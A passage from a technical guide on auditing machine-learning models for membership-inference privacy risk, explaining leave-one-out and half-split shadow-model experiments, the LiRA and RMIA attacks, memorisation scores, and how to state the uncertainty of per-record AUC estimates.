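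Hardware also adds some randomness. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, and the resulting rounding errors can produce slightly different weights even with identical seeds. An auditor can't easily control this and normally has no reason to suppress it, but it shouldn't be the only source of randomness, because the differences may be so small that almost any record would look exposed. Both groups should also run on the same mix of machines, or the attack may detect the machine instead of the record.

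The auditor should not compare IN and OUT models only in pairs that share a seed. If the two models in each pair of the regression example had the same noise, the IN prediction for x = 2 would be 0.4 higher in every pair, and the auditor would report a perfect attack when the true AUC is 0.56. A real attacker has only the target model and can't compare it with another model that had the same noise. Step 5 avoids the problem by comparing every IN score with every OUT score. Guépin and colleagues also gave the two groups different seeds.

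An audit that varies the random seed assumes the attacker doesn't know it, and that assumption can fail. Many training scripts set the seed to a fixed number such as 42, and researchers often publish their scripts. Someone who has the script, the other records and similar hardware could train the model with and without the record and see which version matches. The initial weights and batch order don't protect the record from that attacker, so an audit that varies them will underestimate the risk. Keeping the seed secret takes little effort and helps guard against this attack.

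### The idealised attack

In the leave-one-out attack of Ye and colleagues, which they call Attack L, the attacker sets a loss threshold from the OUT models' losses on the target record. For an FPR of 5%, an attacker with 100 OUT models would set it at about the fifth-lowest loss. The attacker declares the record a member if the target model's loss on it is below the threshold. The attack needs no IN models, and the attacker can choose the threshold before querying the target model.

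Ye and colleagues call the attack "idealized" because it removes every source of uncertainty except the randomness of training and the record's membership. Only someone with all the other records can do this. Their attack with imitation models, which an outsider could run, classified 80% of training records the same way as Attack L at an FPR of about 30%.

They also used Attack L to evaluate weaker attacks. They sorted training records by which attacks had recognised them on at least 80% of the target models, then ran Attack L on 50 models trained with and without each record. An attack that sets a separate threshold for each record had recognised about 450 records that attacks applying one threshold to many records had missed. These were the most vulnerable, and Attack L reached an AUC of up to 0.984 on records of this kind. About 125 other records had been recognised only by the shared-threshold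 attacks, and they were less vulnerable than training records picked at random. A shared threshold tends to catch records with a low loss, including some that are simply easy to predict. Without the leave-one-out models, those 125 records would have looked like successes for the shared-threshold attacks.

### Leave-one-out distinguishability

If the distribution of a model's outputs had a formula, as it does in the regression example, an auditor could calculate a record's exposure without training the two groups of models. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, derive such a formula for an idealised neural network. They define leave-one-out distinguishability (LOOD) as

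$$\text{LOOD}(Q; D, D') = \text{dist}\big(f_D(Q),\, f_{D'}(Q)\big).$$

Here D and D′ are datasets that differ in the target record (or in a group of records), Q is one or more queries, and f_D(Q) is the distribution of predictions on Q across the randomness of training on D. The choice of distance determines which quantity is measured. The distance between the mean predictions corresponds to measures of influence and memorisation, such as how much more often a model gets a record right after training on it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two distributions, is used to measure leakage.

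Their formula comes from modelling the network's predictions as a Gaussian process, in which the predictions for any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. A kernel function K specifies how strongly the predictions for two inputs vary together. The outputs of a randomly initialised network approach such a process as its layers get wider, with a kernel that depends on the architecture. After conditioning on training inputs D with labels y_D and label noise of variance σ², the prediction for a query q has the mean and variance

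$$\mu = K_{qD}(K_{DD}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y_D, \qquad v = K_{qq} - K_{qD}(K_{DD}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{Dq}.$$

The auditor calculates both with and without the target record, then puts the results into the formula for the KL divergence between two normal distributions:

$$\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{v_{\text{in}}}{v_{\text{out}}} - 1 + \frac{v_{\text{out}}}{v_{\text{in}}} + \frac{(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{v_{\text{in}}}\right).$$

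In the regression example with a noise standard deviation of 2, the variances are equal, so only the last term remains. The divergence is 0.02 for the record at x = 2 and about 3.1 for the one at x = 9.8.

For neural networks, the variances of the IN and OUT predictions can differ greatly, because training on a record makes the models' predictions for it more consistent. The two groups might have the same average prediction for the target while the OUT predictions are far more scattered. In an experiment with 200 target records and a training set of 1,000 small photographs, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues found records with a small difference in means but a high attack AUC, especially when the target was an image of random pixels. The KL divergence tracked the AUC much better than the difference in means did. An auditor who compares only the average confidence of the two groups can therefore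 miss vulnerable records.

The main test compared the formula with real retraining. The attack's success against the Gaussian process models correlated strongly with its success against networks trained in the ordinary way on the same leave-one-out datasets. The difference in means also predicted how much a network's output would change after retraining, and did so better than two established approximations, influence functions and TracIn. Training 4,500 fully connected networks for the comparison took 100 hours of GPU time, while calculating leave-one-out distinguishability (LOOD) for the same setting took 40 minutes.

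The method also helps to show whether the auditor should query the target record itself, as in step 3, or something close to it. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues proved that, for many kernels, small changes to the query around the target have no first-order effect on LOOD, which is a necessary condition for the target to be the most revealing query. They then shifted the query away from 70 targets in random directions, by up to 50 units either way. The most revealing query was always the target itself for the Gaussian process models, and was close to it for trained networks, at −2.4 units on average with a standard deviation of 6.0. However, if the training code normalises the data using statistics of the dataset, some other queries can reveal more than the target does.

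Because the calculation is fast, it can also compare network designs. It predicted more leakage from smooth activation functions such as GeLU than from ReLU, and retrained networks showed the same pattern for 20 target records.

However, LOOD doesn't replace the experiment. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network and its Gaussian process counterpart perform differently. They argue that the Gaussian process captures the early stages of training, when networks learn many of their features, so its properties should carry over at least in part. Much of their evidence comes from fully connected networks that distinguish photographs of cars from those of planes, which is weak support for using the method on a large modern model. The formula also uses the randomness of the Gaussian process in place of the seeds, batch orders and augmentation of the data holder's own code,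 so it is better suited to ranking records than to estimating an AUC. And since the KL divergence is an average, it can be small even when a few rare outputs would reveal that the record was in the training data. A DP guarantee has to cover those outputs too, so a small KL divergence can't confirm one.

### What the experiment costs

One target record requires m IN models and m OUT models. A second target needs no new IN models, because the full dataset contains both records, but it does need its own m OUT models. For n records, the total is

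$$m + nm = m(n+1).$$

With m = 500, testing one record requires 1,000 models, testing ten requires 5,500, and testing every record in a dataset of 1,000 requires 500,500. If each model took a minute to train, training all 500,500 on one machine would take almost a year. Using m = 50 reduces the total to 50,050 but makes the estimates much less precise. The errors in these estimates are also related because all the records share the same IN models. If those 50 models happen to be unusual, many of the AUCs can be inaccurate at once.

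Using Alice's OUT models as extra IN models for Bob would make his IN and OUT groups differ in more than his membership. Those models were trained on Bob's record but not Alice's, whereas all of Bob's OUT models were trained on Alice's. If Alice's record is a near-copy of Bob's, this difference could change his result considerably.

### When the design is worth the cost

The leave-one-out design is practical when the models are small, as with regressions and many generators of synthetic tables, or when only a few records matter. A hospital might test the record of one patient who has objected to the release of a model, or ten records flagged by a method that needs less compute. With m = 500, testing those ten would take 5,500 models, about 1% of the number needed to test all 1,000 records in the earlier example.

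Researchers also need leave-one-out experiments to check faster methods. If a fast score and the estimate it is tested against both average over different datasets, their agreement is weak evidence about fixed-dataset risk. Retraining with and without the same record gives a direct comparison, even if researchers do this for only 50 or 100 targets.

DP audits are the most established use of leave-one-out experiments. The auditor can use every training run on one pair of neighbouring datasets, and the target is often a canary, a record invented or chosen because it should be easy to detect. Annamalai and colleagues report that audits based on false positives and false negatives need thousands or even millions of observations for reasonable confidence intervals, and that better statistical methods have reduced this to around a thousand runs. Testing several canaries in each run reduces it to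 a few hundred. Some newer audits need only one or two runs, but for deep learning they either give loose estimates or require changes to the training algorithm. Audits that change the algorithm may miss bugs in the code that the data holder actually uses. Testing that code unmodified may still require hundreds of training runs, which is rarely possible for a large language model.

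## Running a shadow-model experiment that covers every record

A leave-one-out experiment needs new OUT models for every target because each OUT model leaves out just one record. A model trained on half of the records is an IN model for that half and an OUT model for the rest. With this half-split design, 1,000 models give every record about 500 IN models and 500 OUT models, however many records there are. The leave-one-out design would need 500,500 models to give each of 1,000 records 500 of each type.

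The two designs don't measure the same thing, though. A half-split experiment gives each record's average-dataset risk, not its fixed-dataset risk.

### The table of models and records

The auditor begins by drawing up a table with a row for each model and a column for each record. A 1 means that the model will train on the record, and a 0 means that it won't:

| | Alice | Bob | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
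| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alice's IN models are 1 and 3, and Bob's are 1 and 4. After training, the auditor queries every model on every record and saves the outputs in a second table of the same shape. With the two tables, the auditor can test any attack that uses these outputs, without training any more models. If some patients have several records each, the columns should stand for patients.

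Putting each record in half the models gives the most precise comparison of its IN and OUT means, because the smaller group limits the precision. If each record were in 900 of the 1,000 models, the comparison would be about as precise as with 360 models split evenly.

The simplest way to fill in the table is to draw a separate random half of the records for each model. The number of IN models then varies between records. With 1,000 models, this variation does little harm, since 95% of records have between about 470 and 530 IN models. With 16 models, about 8% of records have four or fewer IN models or four or fewer OUT models. With eight models, nearly 1% have no IN models or no OUT models.

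Training models in complementary pairs avoids this. The auditor shuffles the records, cuts the list in two, and trains one model on each half. Each record is in the training set of exactly one model per pair, so 500 pairs give every record exactly 500 IN models and 500 OUT models. The table above shows two such pairs. However, the two models in a pair are not independent. For example, if Alice and her near-twin are in the same half, the other model trains on neither. An auditor who estimates uncertainty by resampling the models should therefore resample whole pairs.

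### An early experiment with 100 models

Long and colleagues used complementary pairs to test their attack, which identified vulnerable records in models that did not overfit. They set aside 20,000 records from the Adult census data, split them randomly in half 50 times, and trained a target model on each half. This produced 100 target models, and each record was in the training data of exactly 50. They did the same with 20,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with 200 records from a breast cancer dataset.

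The attack learned from a separate group of models, trained on records that the researchers had kept apart from the target models' data. For each target record, it used these models' losses to estimate how often an OUT model would have a loss as low as the target model's. If the answer was less than 1% of the time, the attack declared the record a member. Long and colleagues tried this only on records that seemed to have no close neighbours, judging by the outputs of the separate models' last layer:

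| Data | Records attacked | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 73.9% (591 of 800) | 5.3% (42 of 800) |
| Adult | 13 | 5.2% (34 of 650) | 1.8% (12 of 650) |
| Cancer | 5 | 3.2% (8 of 250) | 0.4% (1 of 250) |

With a cut-off of 1%, the FPR should have been about 1%, but on MNIST it was five times that. An attacker with only one target model could not have noticed this. The attack's performance also varied between records, which can't be seen from the totals. For example, it detected one handwritten digit in all 50 of that digit's IN models and wrongly reported it in only two of the 50 OUT models.

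Long and colleagues also found an Adult record that this attack missed in all 50 IN models. They then queried the target models on 15 other records, chosen because outputs on them tended to change when the target was added to the training data. Combining these queries detected the target in seven of the 50 IN models, with no false positives. A table that holds only each model's output on the target can therefore miss some exposure.

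### How LiRA scores a record

The simplest attack applies one loss threshold to every record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a model trained on half of CIFAR-10. The attack was correct about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the evidence of membership should have been strongest. Many of these images had low losses because they were easy to classify.

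Carlini and colleagues developed LiRA to compare each record with its own history. They trained 256 models on halves of the dataset, with each record in exactly 128. For each record, the attack converts the models' confidences p in the correct label into logits:

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A confidence can't exceed 1, so a well-fitted record's confidences bunch up just below 1. The logit spreads them out, turning confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that a record's logits roughly follow a normal distribution, unlike its confidences and losses.

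The logit calculation can fail when a very high confidence is rounded to exactly 1, which makes 1 − p zero. To avoid this, Carlini and colleagues replace 1 − p with the sum of the probabilities of all the wrong classes. This requires the model's full list of probabilities, so the auditor should save that list or calculate the logit before discarding it.

LiRA then fits one normal distribution to the logits of the record's IN models and another to those of its OUT models. If the fits have means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out, the membership score for a target model with logit s is the log of the likelihood ratio:

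$$\log\Lambda = \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}} + \frac{(s-\mu_{\text{out}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{out}}^2} - \frac{(s-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{in}}^2}.$$

Suppose that the logits from a record's IN models have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, those from its OUT models have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the target model's logit is 3.5, a confidence of about 97%. The three terms of the log ratio are then 0.41 + 1.39 − 0.125, which sum to about 1.67. This output is therefore e^1.67, or about 5.3, times as likely from an IN model as from an OUT model.

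The probability that the record is a member also depends on how likely membership was before the attack. If the attacker initially thought membership was as likely as not, the probability rises from 50% to 84%. If only one in 100 people on the attacker's list was in the data, it rises from 1% to about 5%.

In this example, the score rises with the logit, peaks at 6.4, and then falls. Above about 10.2, LiRA would rate the record as more likely to be a non-member, even though the model's confidence is extremely high. This is because the OUT distribution is wider, so its density eventually exceeds that of the IN distribution. The reversal hardly matters here, since a logit of 10.2 is more than six standard deviations above the IN mean. It could matter if the auditor had estimated the standard deviations from only a few models.

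### Attacking without IN models

The version of LiRA described so far is called online, because an attacker who learns of a new target record has to train IN models on it. The offline version uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It asks how unusual the target model's logit would be for an OUT model:

$$\Lambda_{\text{off}} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right).$$

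For the record above, this is Φ(2.5/1.5), or about 0.95, so about 5% of OUT models would have a logit of 3.5 or more.

Researchers disagree about how much weaker the attack is without IN models. Carlini and colleagues reported that, at an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's TPR was at most 20% lower, in relative terms, than the online version's. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code and got much weaker results. On CIFAR-10, their AUC was 0.55 for the offline version and 0.72 for the online one. They noted that two earlier papers, one of which Shokri co-wrote, had found the same discrepancy.

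An auditor with a half-split table can ignore this dispute, since the table already includes IN models for every record. The offline version is mainly useful for finding out what an attacker with fewer resources could do.

### What each part of LiRA adds

Carlini and colleagues started from the single loss threshold and added the parts of LiRA one at a time. These are the TPRs on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%:

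| Version of the attack | With IN and OUT models | With OUT models only |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each record | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Logits instead of losses | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Normal distributions | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Several queries per record | 8.4% | 7.1% |

The last row uses altered copies of the image. Many image classifiers train on flipped and shifted versions of each image as well as the original, so the attacker can query those too. Adding the mirror image raised the TPR from 5.6% to 7.5%, and using 18 versions raised it to 8.4%. Using all 162 possible versions did not raise it further.

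LiRA combines the queries as if their results varied independently from model to model. But a model that is unusually confident about a picture is probably also confident about its mirror image, so the method counts some evidence twice. The combined score can still work for ranking, but an auditor shouldn't read a ratio of 1,000 from 18 queries as odds of 1,000 to 1.

The normal distributions also let an attacker set thresholds for very low FPRs. With 128 OUT models, an attacker who sets a threshold by counting can't target an FPR below about one in 128, whereas a fitted curve extends beyond the most extreme model's output. However, the attack then depends on the curve's shape being right where there is no data to check it. Measuring such a low FPR also takes many OUT outputs, which Carlini and colleagues obtained by pooling thousands of records. For a single record with 500 OUT models, the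 lowest nonzero FPR an auditor can observe is 0.2%.

With few models, the standard deviations are the hardest to estimate. An estimate from eight IN models is typically wrong by about 27%, compared with 6% for 128. Carlini and colleagues found that with fewer than 64 models in total, it is better to keep separate means for each record but use one IN variance and one OUT variance for the whole dataset. Sharing variances came close to their best results with 16 models. With 1,024 models, it lowered the TPR from 8.4% to 7.9%, presumably because records differ in how much their logits vary.

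### What LiRA adds for a single record

Most of these gains come from putting different records on a common scale, which matters when one threshold is used for all of them. An auditor who ranks one record's IN models against its own OUT models needs this scaling less. If the two fitted distributions have the same variance and the IN mean is higher, the LiRA score always increases with the logit, so it gives the same ranking and AUC as the raw logits. In the worked example the variances differ, but the ranking changes only for logits above 6.4, which are rare.

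A half-split audit can report an AUC for each record without fitting any distributions to the scores. LiRA is useful when the auditor wants to simulate an attacker who tests a long list of people, or to combine several queries.

The fitted means and standard deviations can also show which records stand out. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, trained shadow models on the result, and divided the distance between each image's IN and OUT means by the sum of the two standard deviations. This figure was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, higher for images of the same kinds of object from another collection, and much higher for CIFAR-10 test images with random labels. For the worked record, it is 3/2.5, or 1.2.

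### RMIA

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed their Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) for attackers with only a few shadow models, which they call reference models. It compares the target record x with many other records z from the same population, asking each time whether the target model is more likely to have resulted from training on x or from training on z. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for one such pair is

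$$\text{LR}(x,z) = \frac{\Pr(\text{model}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{model}\mid z)} = \frac{c(x)/\bar{c}(x)}{c(z)/\bar{c}(z)}.$$

Here c is the target model's confidence in a record's correct label, and c̄ is the average confidence of the reference models. The membership score is the share of population records z for which this ratio is at least γ. Zarifzadeh and colleagues set γ to 2 but found that the value made little difference.

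Suppose the target model's confidence in x is 0.97 and the reference models' average is 0.80, so that the ratio for x is 1.21. Four population records give these figures:

| Population record | Target model | Reference average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| z₂ | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| z₃ | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| z₄ | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

With γ = 1, x beats three of the four, so its score is 0.75. The target model is more confident about z₃ than about x, but so are the reference models, and the ratio accounts for this.

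RMIA needs fewer models than LiRA because it estimates only one average per record from them, while LiRA estimates a mean and a spread for both the IN and the OUT models. RMIA uses population records to estimate how large a ratio can get when the target model has not trained on the record. A few thousand population records are enough. On CIFAR-10, using 2,500 instead of 25,000 reduced the AUC only from 0.692 to 0.683.

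The average c̄(x) should come from equal numbers of IN and OUT models. If only OUT models are available, the offline version estimates the IN average as a × (OUT average) + (1 − a), where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.3, the value Zarifzadeh and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, an OUT average of 0.65 gives an estimated IN average of 0.895 and an overall average of about 0.77.

They compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, pooling all records and averaging over ten target models:

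| Reference models | AUC, LiRA offline | AUC, LiRA online | AUC, RMIA offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | not possible | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.640 | 0.701 |
| 4 | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.710 |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.717 |

RMIA's advantage is large with one or two models and nearly disappears with hundreds. With 254 models, its online version scored 0.723 and LiRA scored 0.720. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, LiRA was slightly ahead, with 0.915 to RMIA's 0.910. RMIA kept an advantage on CIFAR-10 when no false positives were allowed. Its TPR was 3.2% and LiRA's was 2.0%, although both figures varied a lot between target models.

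Some models are more confident than others on all records, which makes a single record's IN and OUT outputs harder to tell apart. Unlike LiRA, RMIA can correct for part of this variation, because it compares the target model's output on x with its outputs on other records. Published comparisons mostly pool the records, so they don't show how much this improves a per-record AUC.

### Newer attacks

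*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) shows that LiRA and RMIA belong to one family of attacks, which differ in how many quantities they estimate separately for each record, and recommends choosing among them based on the number of shadow models. It also introduces BaVarIA, a version of LiRA for small numbers of models. BaVarIA starts with a prior distribution for the variance and updates it using the record's shadow-model results, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between a noisy estimate for each record and a shared variance that ignores real differences between records.

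Another approach makes the shadow models more like the target model. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) criticises LiRA and RMIA for training shadow models without using what the attacker can learn from the target. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes an attack by Galichin and colleagues that trains the shadow models partly on the target's outputs. The attack improved on LiRA in image classification, but training still took the most computation.

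These tailored attacks are better suited to someone with a single target model than to an auditor with a half-split table. The auditor treats each of the 1,000 models as a target in turn, and each target would need its own shadow models. At 100 shadow models per target, the auditor would have to train another 100,000 models.

Some of the reported improvements may also be smaller than they look. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* reports that researchers now commonly compare new attacks with LiRA using 64 or 128 shadow models, because the full version with 256 can take about six days for CIFAR-10 on an A100 GPU. An attack that beats this reduced LiRA might not beat the full version. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for attacks that use shadow models.

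### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used random subsets for a different purpose. They wanted to know which training labels a model gets right only because it has seen them. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S, and a record i with features x_i and label y_i, they define memorisation as

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

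The first probability is how often a model h classifies the record correctly after training on the full dataset, and the second is how often it does so after training on the dataset without that record. Estimating this leave-one-out quantity directly for 50,000 records with a standard deviation below 0.1 would require training millions of models.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. They scored each record by the share of IN models that classified it correctly minus the share of OUT models that did. They used 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. With 4,000 models, a record has about 2,800 IN models and 1,200 OUT models. If 98% of the IN models and 35% of the OUT models classify it correctly, its score is 0.63. Feldman and Zhang proved that the typical error of these estimates is at most about 0.035 with 4,000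 models and 0.05 with 2,000. This is the error in estimating average memorisation across random subsets, which can differ from memorisation in the full dataset.

The memorisation score equals the attacker's advantage for an attack that answers "member" whenever the target model classifies the record correctly. The attack's TPR is the share of IN models that classify the record correctly, its FPR is the share of OUT models that do, and the score is the difference between the two. This attack is crude because it ignores how confident the model is.

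A record can have a low memorisation score and still be at serious risk from membership inference. Suppose the record in the worked LiRA example belonged to a two-class problem, so that a model classified it correctly whenever its logit was above zero. Nearly all IN models and about 75% of OUT models would classify it correctly, giving a memorisation score of 0.25. But an attack that used a logit threshold of 2.6 would have an advantage of about 0.78, and the AUC would be about 0.95.

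A high score shows that the record is exposed, though not necessarily at a low FPR. For example, a score of 0.3 could mean that all IN models and 70% of OUT models classify the record correctly. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had an estimated score of at least 0.3.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The original network had already learned from every image, so none of the retrained models was a true OUT model.

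Their choice of 70% reduces the mismatch between shadow models trained on half of the data and the released model, which is usually trained on all of it. Suppose a record has three near-copies in the dataset. A random half leaves out all three about 12% of the time, and a random 70% does so about 3% of the time. The full dataset always includes them, so smaller subsets can make the record look more exposed than it will be in the released model. However, larger subsets leave fewer OUT models. When Carlini and colleagues attacked existing models trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, they trained 256 shadow models on random sets of 50,000 from the full 60,000, which gave an average of 213 IN models and only 43 OUT models per image.

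### Testing the attack on models it has not seen

An auditor who fits LiRA to a set of models and then scores those same models will overstate the risk. If a record has no effect on training, its IN and OUT logits come from the same distribution, but their sample means will still differ slightly by chance. LiRA then treats logits closer to the IN mean as evidence of membership, so the attack appears to work on the models that supplied the means. With equal variances, such a record would get an average AUC of about 0.62 from 16 models and 0.51 from 1,000, when the true value is 0.5.

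Holding out one model at a time removes most of this error with almost no extra computation. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) trains M + 1 models, treats each in turn as the target, and uses the other M as shadow models. The auditor only needs to recalculate the means and variances for each target, not train more models. With 1,000 half-split models, every record gets about 1,000 scores, each from a model that was left out when the attack was fitted.

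However, holding out one model can err in the other direction. Removing an IN model with an unusually high logit lowers the IN mean that the attack compares it with, so the record looks less like a member than it should. With complementary pairs, the counts also reveal whether the held-out model was trained on the record. If a record is in exactly 500 of 1,000 models, it is in 499 of the remaining 999 when the held-out model is IN, and in 500 when it is OUT. LiRA doesn't use these counts, but an attack that learns from labelled examples might. Holding out both models of a pair removes this leak, because every record is then in exactly half of the rest.

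Fitting the attack on one batch of models and testing it on another avoids both problems, because every test score comes from the same independent fit. The auditor can then swap the two batches and average the results. If the models are trained in complementary pairs, both models of a pair should go into the same batch.

Settings and thresholds can also leak information. Zarifzadeh and colleagues chose RMIA's value of a by having one existing model attack another, and an auditor should keep the test models out of that step. By default, they used all the records that a target model had not trained on as its population records. An evaluator knows which records those are, but a real attacker would have to find other records from the same population.

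In a half-split experiment, any two models from different pairs share about half of their training records, whereas a real attacker might not have any of the target model's other records. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this overlap helps LiRA, using CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with similar images from ImageNet. The attack did just as well when the shadow models shared no training images with the target, but its TPR fell when the target model was trained on the CIFAR-10 images and the shadow models on the ImageNet ones.

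## Scoring each record and stating the uncertainty

After training, an auditor has two lists of membership scores for each record, one from its IN models and one from its OUT models. The auditor can turn the two lists into one figure in several ways, and the choice can change which records rank as most exposed.

Suppose the record in the LiRA example belongs to Alice. Her IN logits have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and her OUT logits have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Bob's OUT logits have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. So do 95% of his IN logits, but the other 5% of his IN models have memorised his record, and their logits average 9. With an unlimited number of models, the auditor would get these figures:

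| Measure | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 89% | 52.5% |
| AUC from ranks | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| AUC from the Gaussian formula | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 31% | 6% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 5% | 5% |

An attacker who accepts only one false alarm in 1,000 is equally likely to identify Alice or Bob as a training member, even though, by accuracy or AUC, Alice appears highly vulnerable and Bob almost safe.

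### What each measure can miss

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when half of the models are IN. It weights false alarms and missed members equally, so it hides rare but confident identifications like Bob's.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that a careful attacker would never use, so it can rank attacks in the wrong order. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, a single loss threshold had a pooled AUC of 0.60 and offline LiRA had 0.56. But at an FPR of 0.1%, the loss threshold's TPR was 0.1%, no better than guessing, and offline LiRA's was 3.3%. Jälkö and colleagues accept that the AUC may miss low-probability leaks, but still consider it a good measure of the overall risk to the most exposed individuals.

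Instead of ranking the scores, Knolle and colleagues calculated the AUC from the means and variances of the logits, assuming that both groups follow normal distributions:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right), \qquad d = \mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}, \quad v = \sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2.$$

For Alice, this is Φ(3/√3.25), or 0.95. For Bob, the formula gives 0.57 instead of 0.525, because a normal curve can't represent a small cluster of very high logits.

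Both versions can also miss a difference in spread. If a record's IN and OUT logits have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, the AUC of the raw logits is 0.5. An attacker who uses the likelihood ratio can reach an AUC of about 0.80, because a logit far from the mean in either direction probably came from an OUT model. An auditor who sees very different spreads should also calculate the AUC from the likelihood ratios.

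The TPR at a low FPR shows leaks like Bob's, but it describes only one point on the ROC curve. Alice's TPR is only 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, but an attacker who tolerates an FPR of 10% would detect her membership 86% of the time.

A lower bound on ε puts the result in the terms of differential privacy. Solving the DP inequality and its mirror image for ε gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}},$$

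and the auditor can use whichever bound is higher. With δ = 0, Bob's TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1% implies that ε is at least 3.9. So would a TPR of 98% at an FPR of 2%. The bound therefore doesn't show whether an attack nearly always works or works one time in 20.

Attack accuracy also gives a lower bound on ε. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses the fact that, when δ = 0, no attack's accuracy can exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The attack's 89% accuracy on Alice's record implies an ε of at least 2.1, well below the 3.9 implied by her TPR and FPR at the stricter threshold.

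### How many models each measure needs

All of these figures are estimates, and some need far more models than others. The table assumes that half of the models are IN and half are OUT. The last two columns describe an attack that makes no mistakes on them, and use 95% confidence limits:

| Models | Standard error at AUC 0.5 | Standard error at AUC 0.95 | Upper limit on FPR | Lower bound on ε (δ = 0) |
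|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.149 | 0.059 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.073 | 0.029 | 8.9% | 2.3 |
| 200 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.03% | 8.1 |

The standard errors come from a formula for medical imaging by Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They wanted to know how precisely a study could measure a radiologist's ability to tell diseased patients from healthy ones. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, with an AUC of 0.893 and a standard error of 0.032. In a privacy audit, IN models take the place of diseased patients and OUT models take the place of healthy ones. Writing A for the AUC, the formula is

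$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_{\text{in}}-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_{\text{out}}-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}}}, \qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Q₁ is the probability that two random IN models both score higher than one random OUT model, and Q₂ is the probability that one random IN model scores higher than two random OUT models. The formula includes both because different IN-OUT pairs can share a model.

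The simple expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions changed the standard error very little, and that the exponential version slightly overestimated it for high AUCs. With 200 models, the exponential version gives a standard error of 0.016 for Alice, while her actual score distributions give about 0.014.

The 1982 paper is the safer source for the formula, because the version in Knolle and colleagues' paper appears to contain two misprints. It has 1 − A instead of 2 − A in the denominator of Q₁, and it subtracts A instead of A² from Q₁. With 100 IN and 100 OUT models and an AUC of 0.95, the misprinted version would give a standard error of 0.42. Knolle and colleagues report small standard errors for all their records, so they probably used the correct formula.

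The Gaussian AUC is only slightly more precise than the rank-based AUC. With 200 models, its standard error is about 0.040 instead of 0.041 at an AUC of 0.5, and 0.013 instead of 0.014 for Alice. An auditor who has saved all the scores therefore gains little by assuming normal distributions. If the two AUCs differ by much more than their standard errors, the auditor should look at a histogram of the scores.

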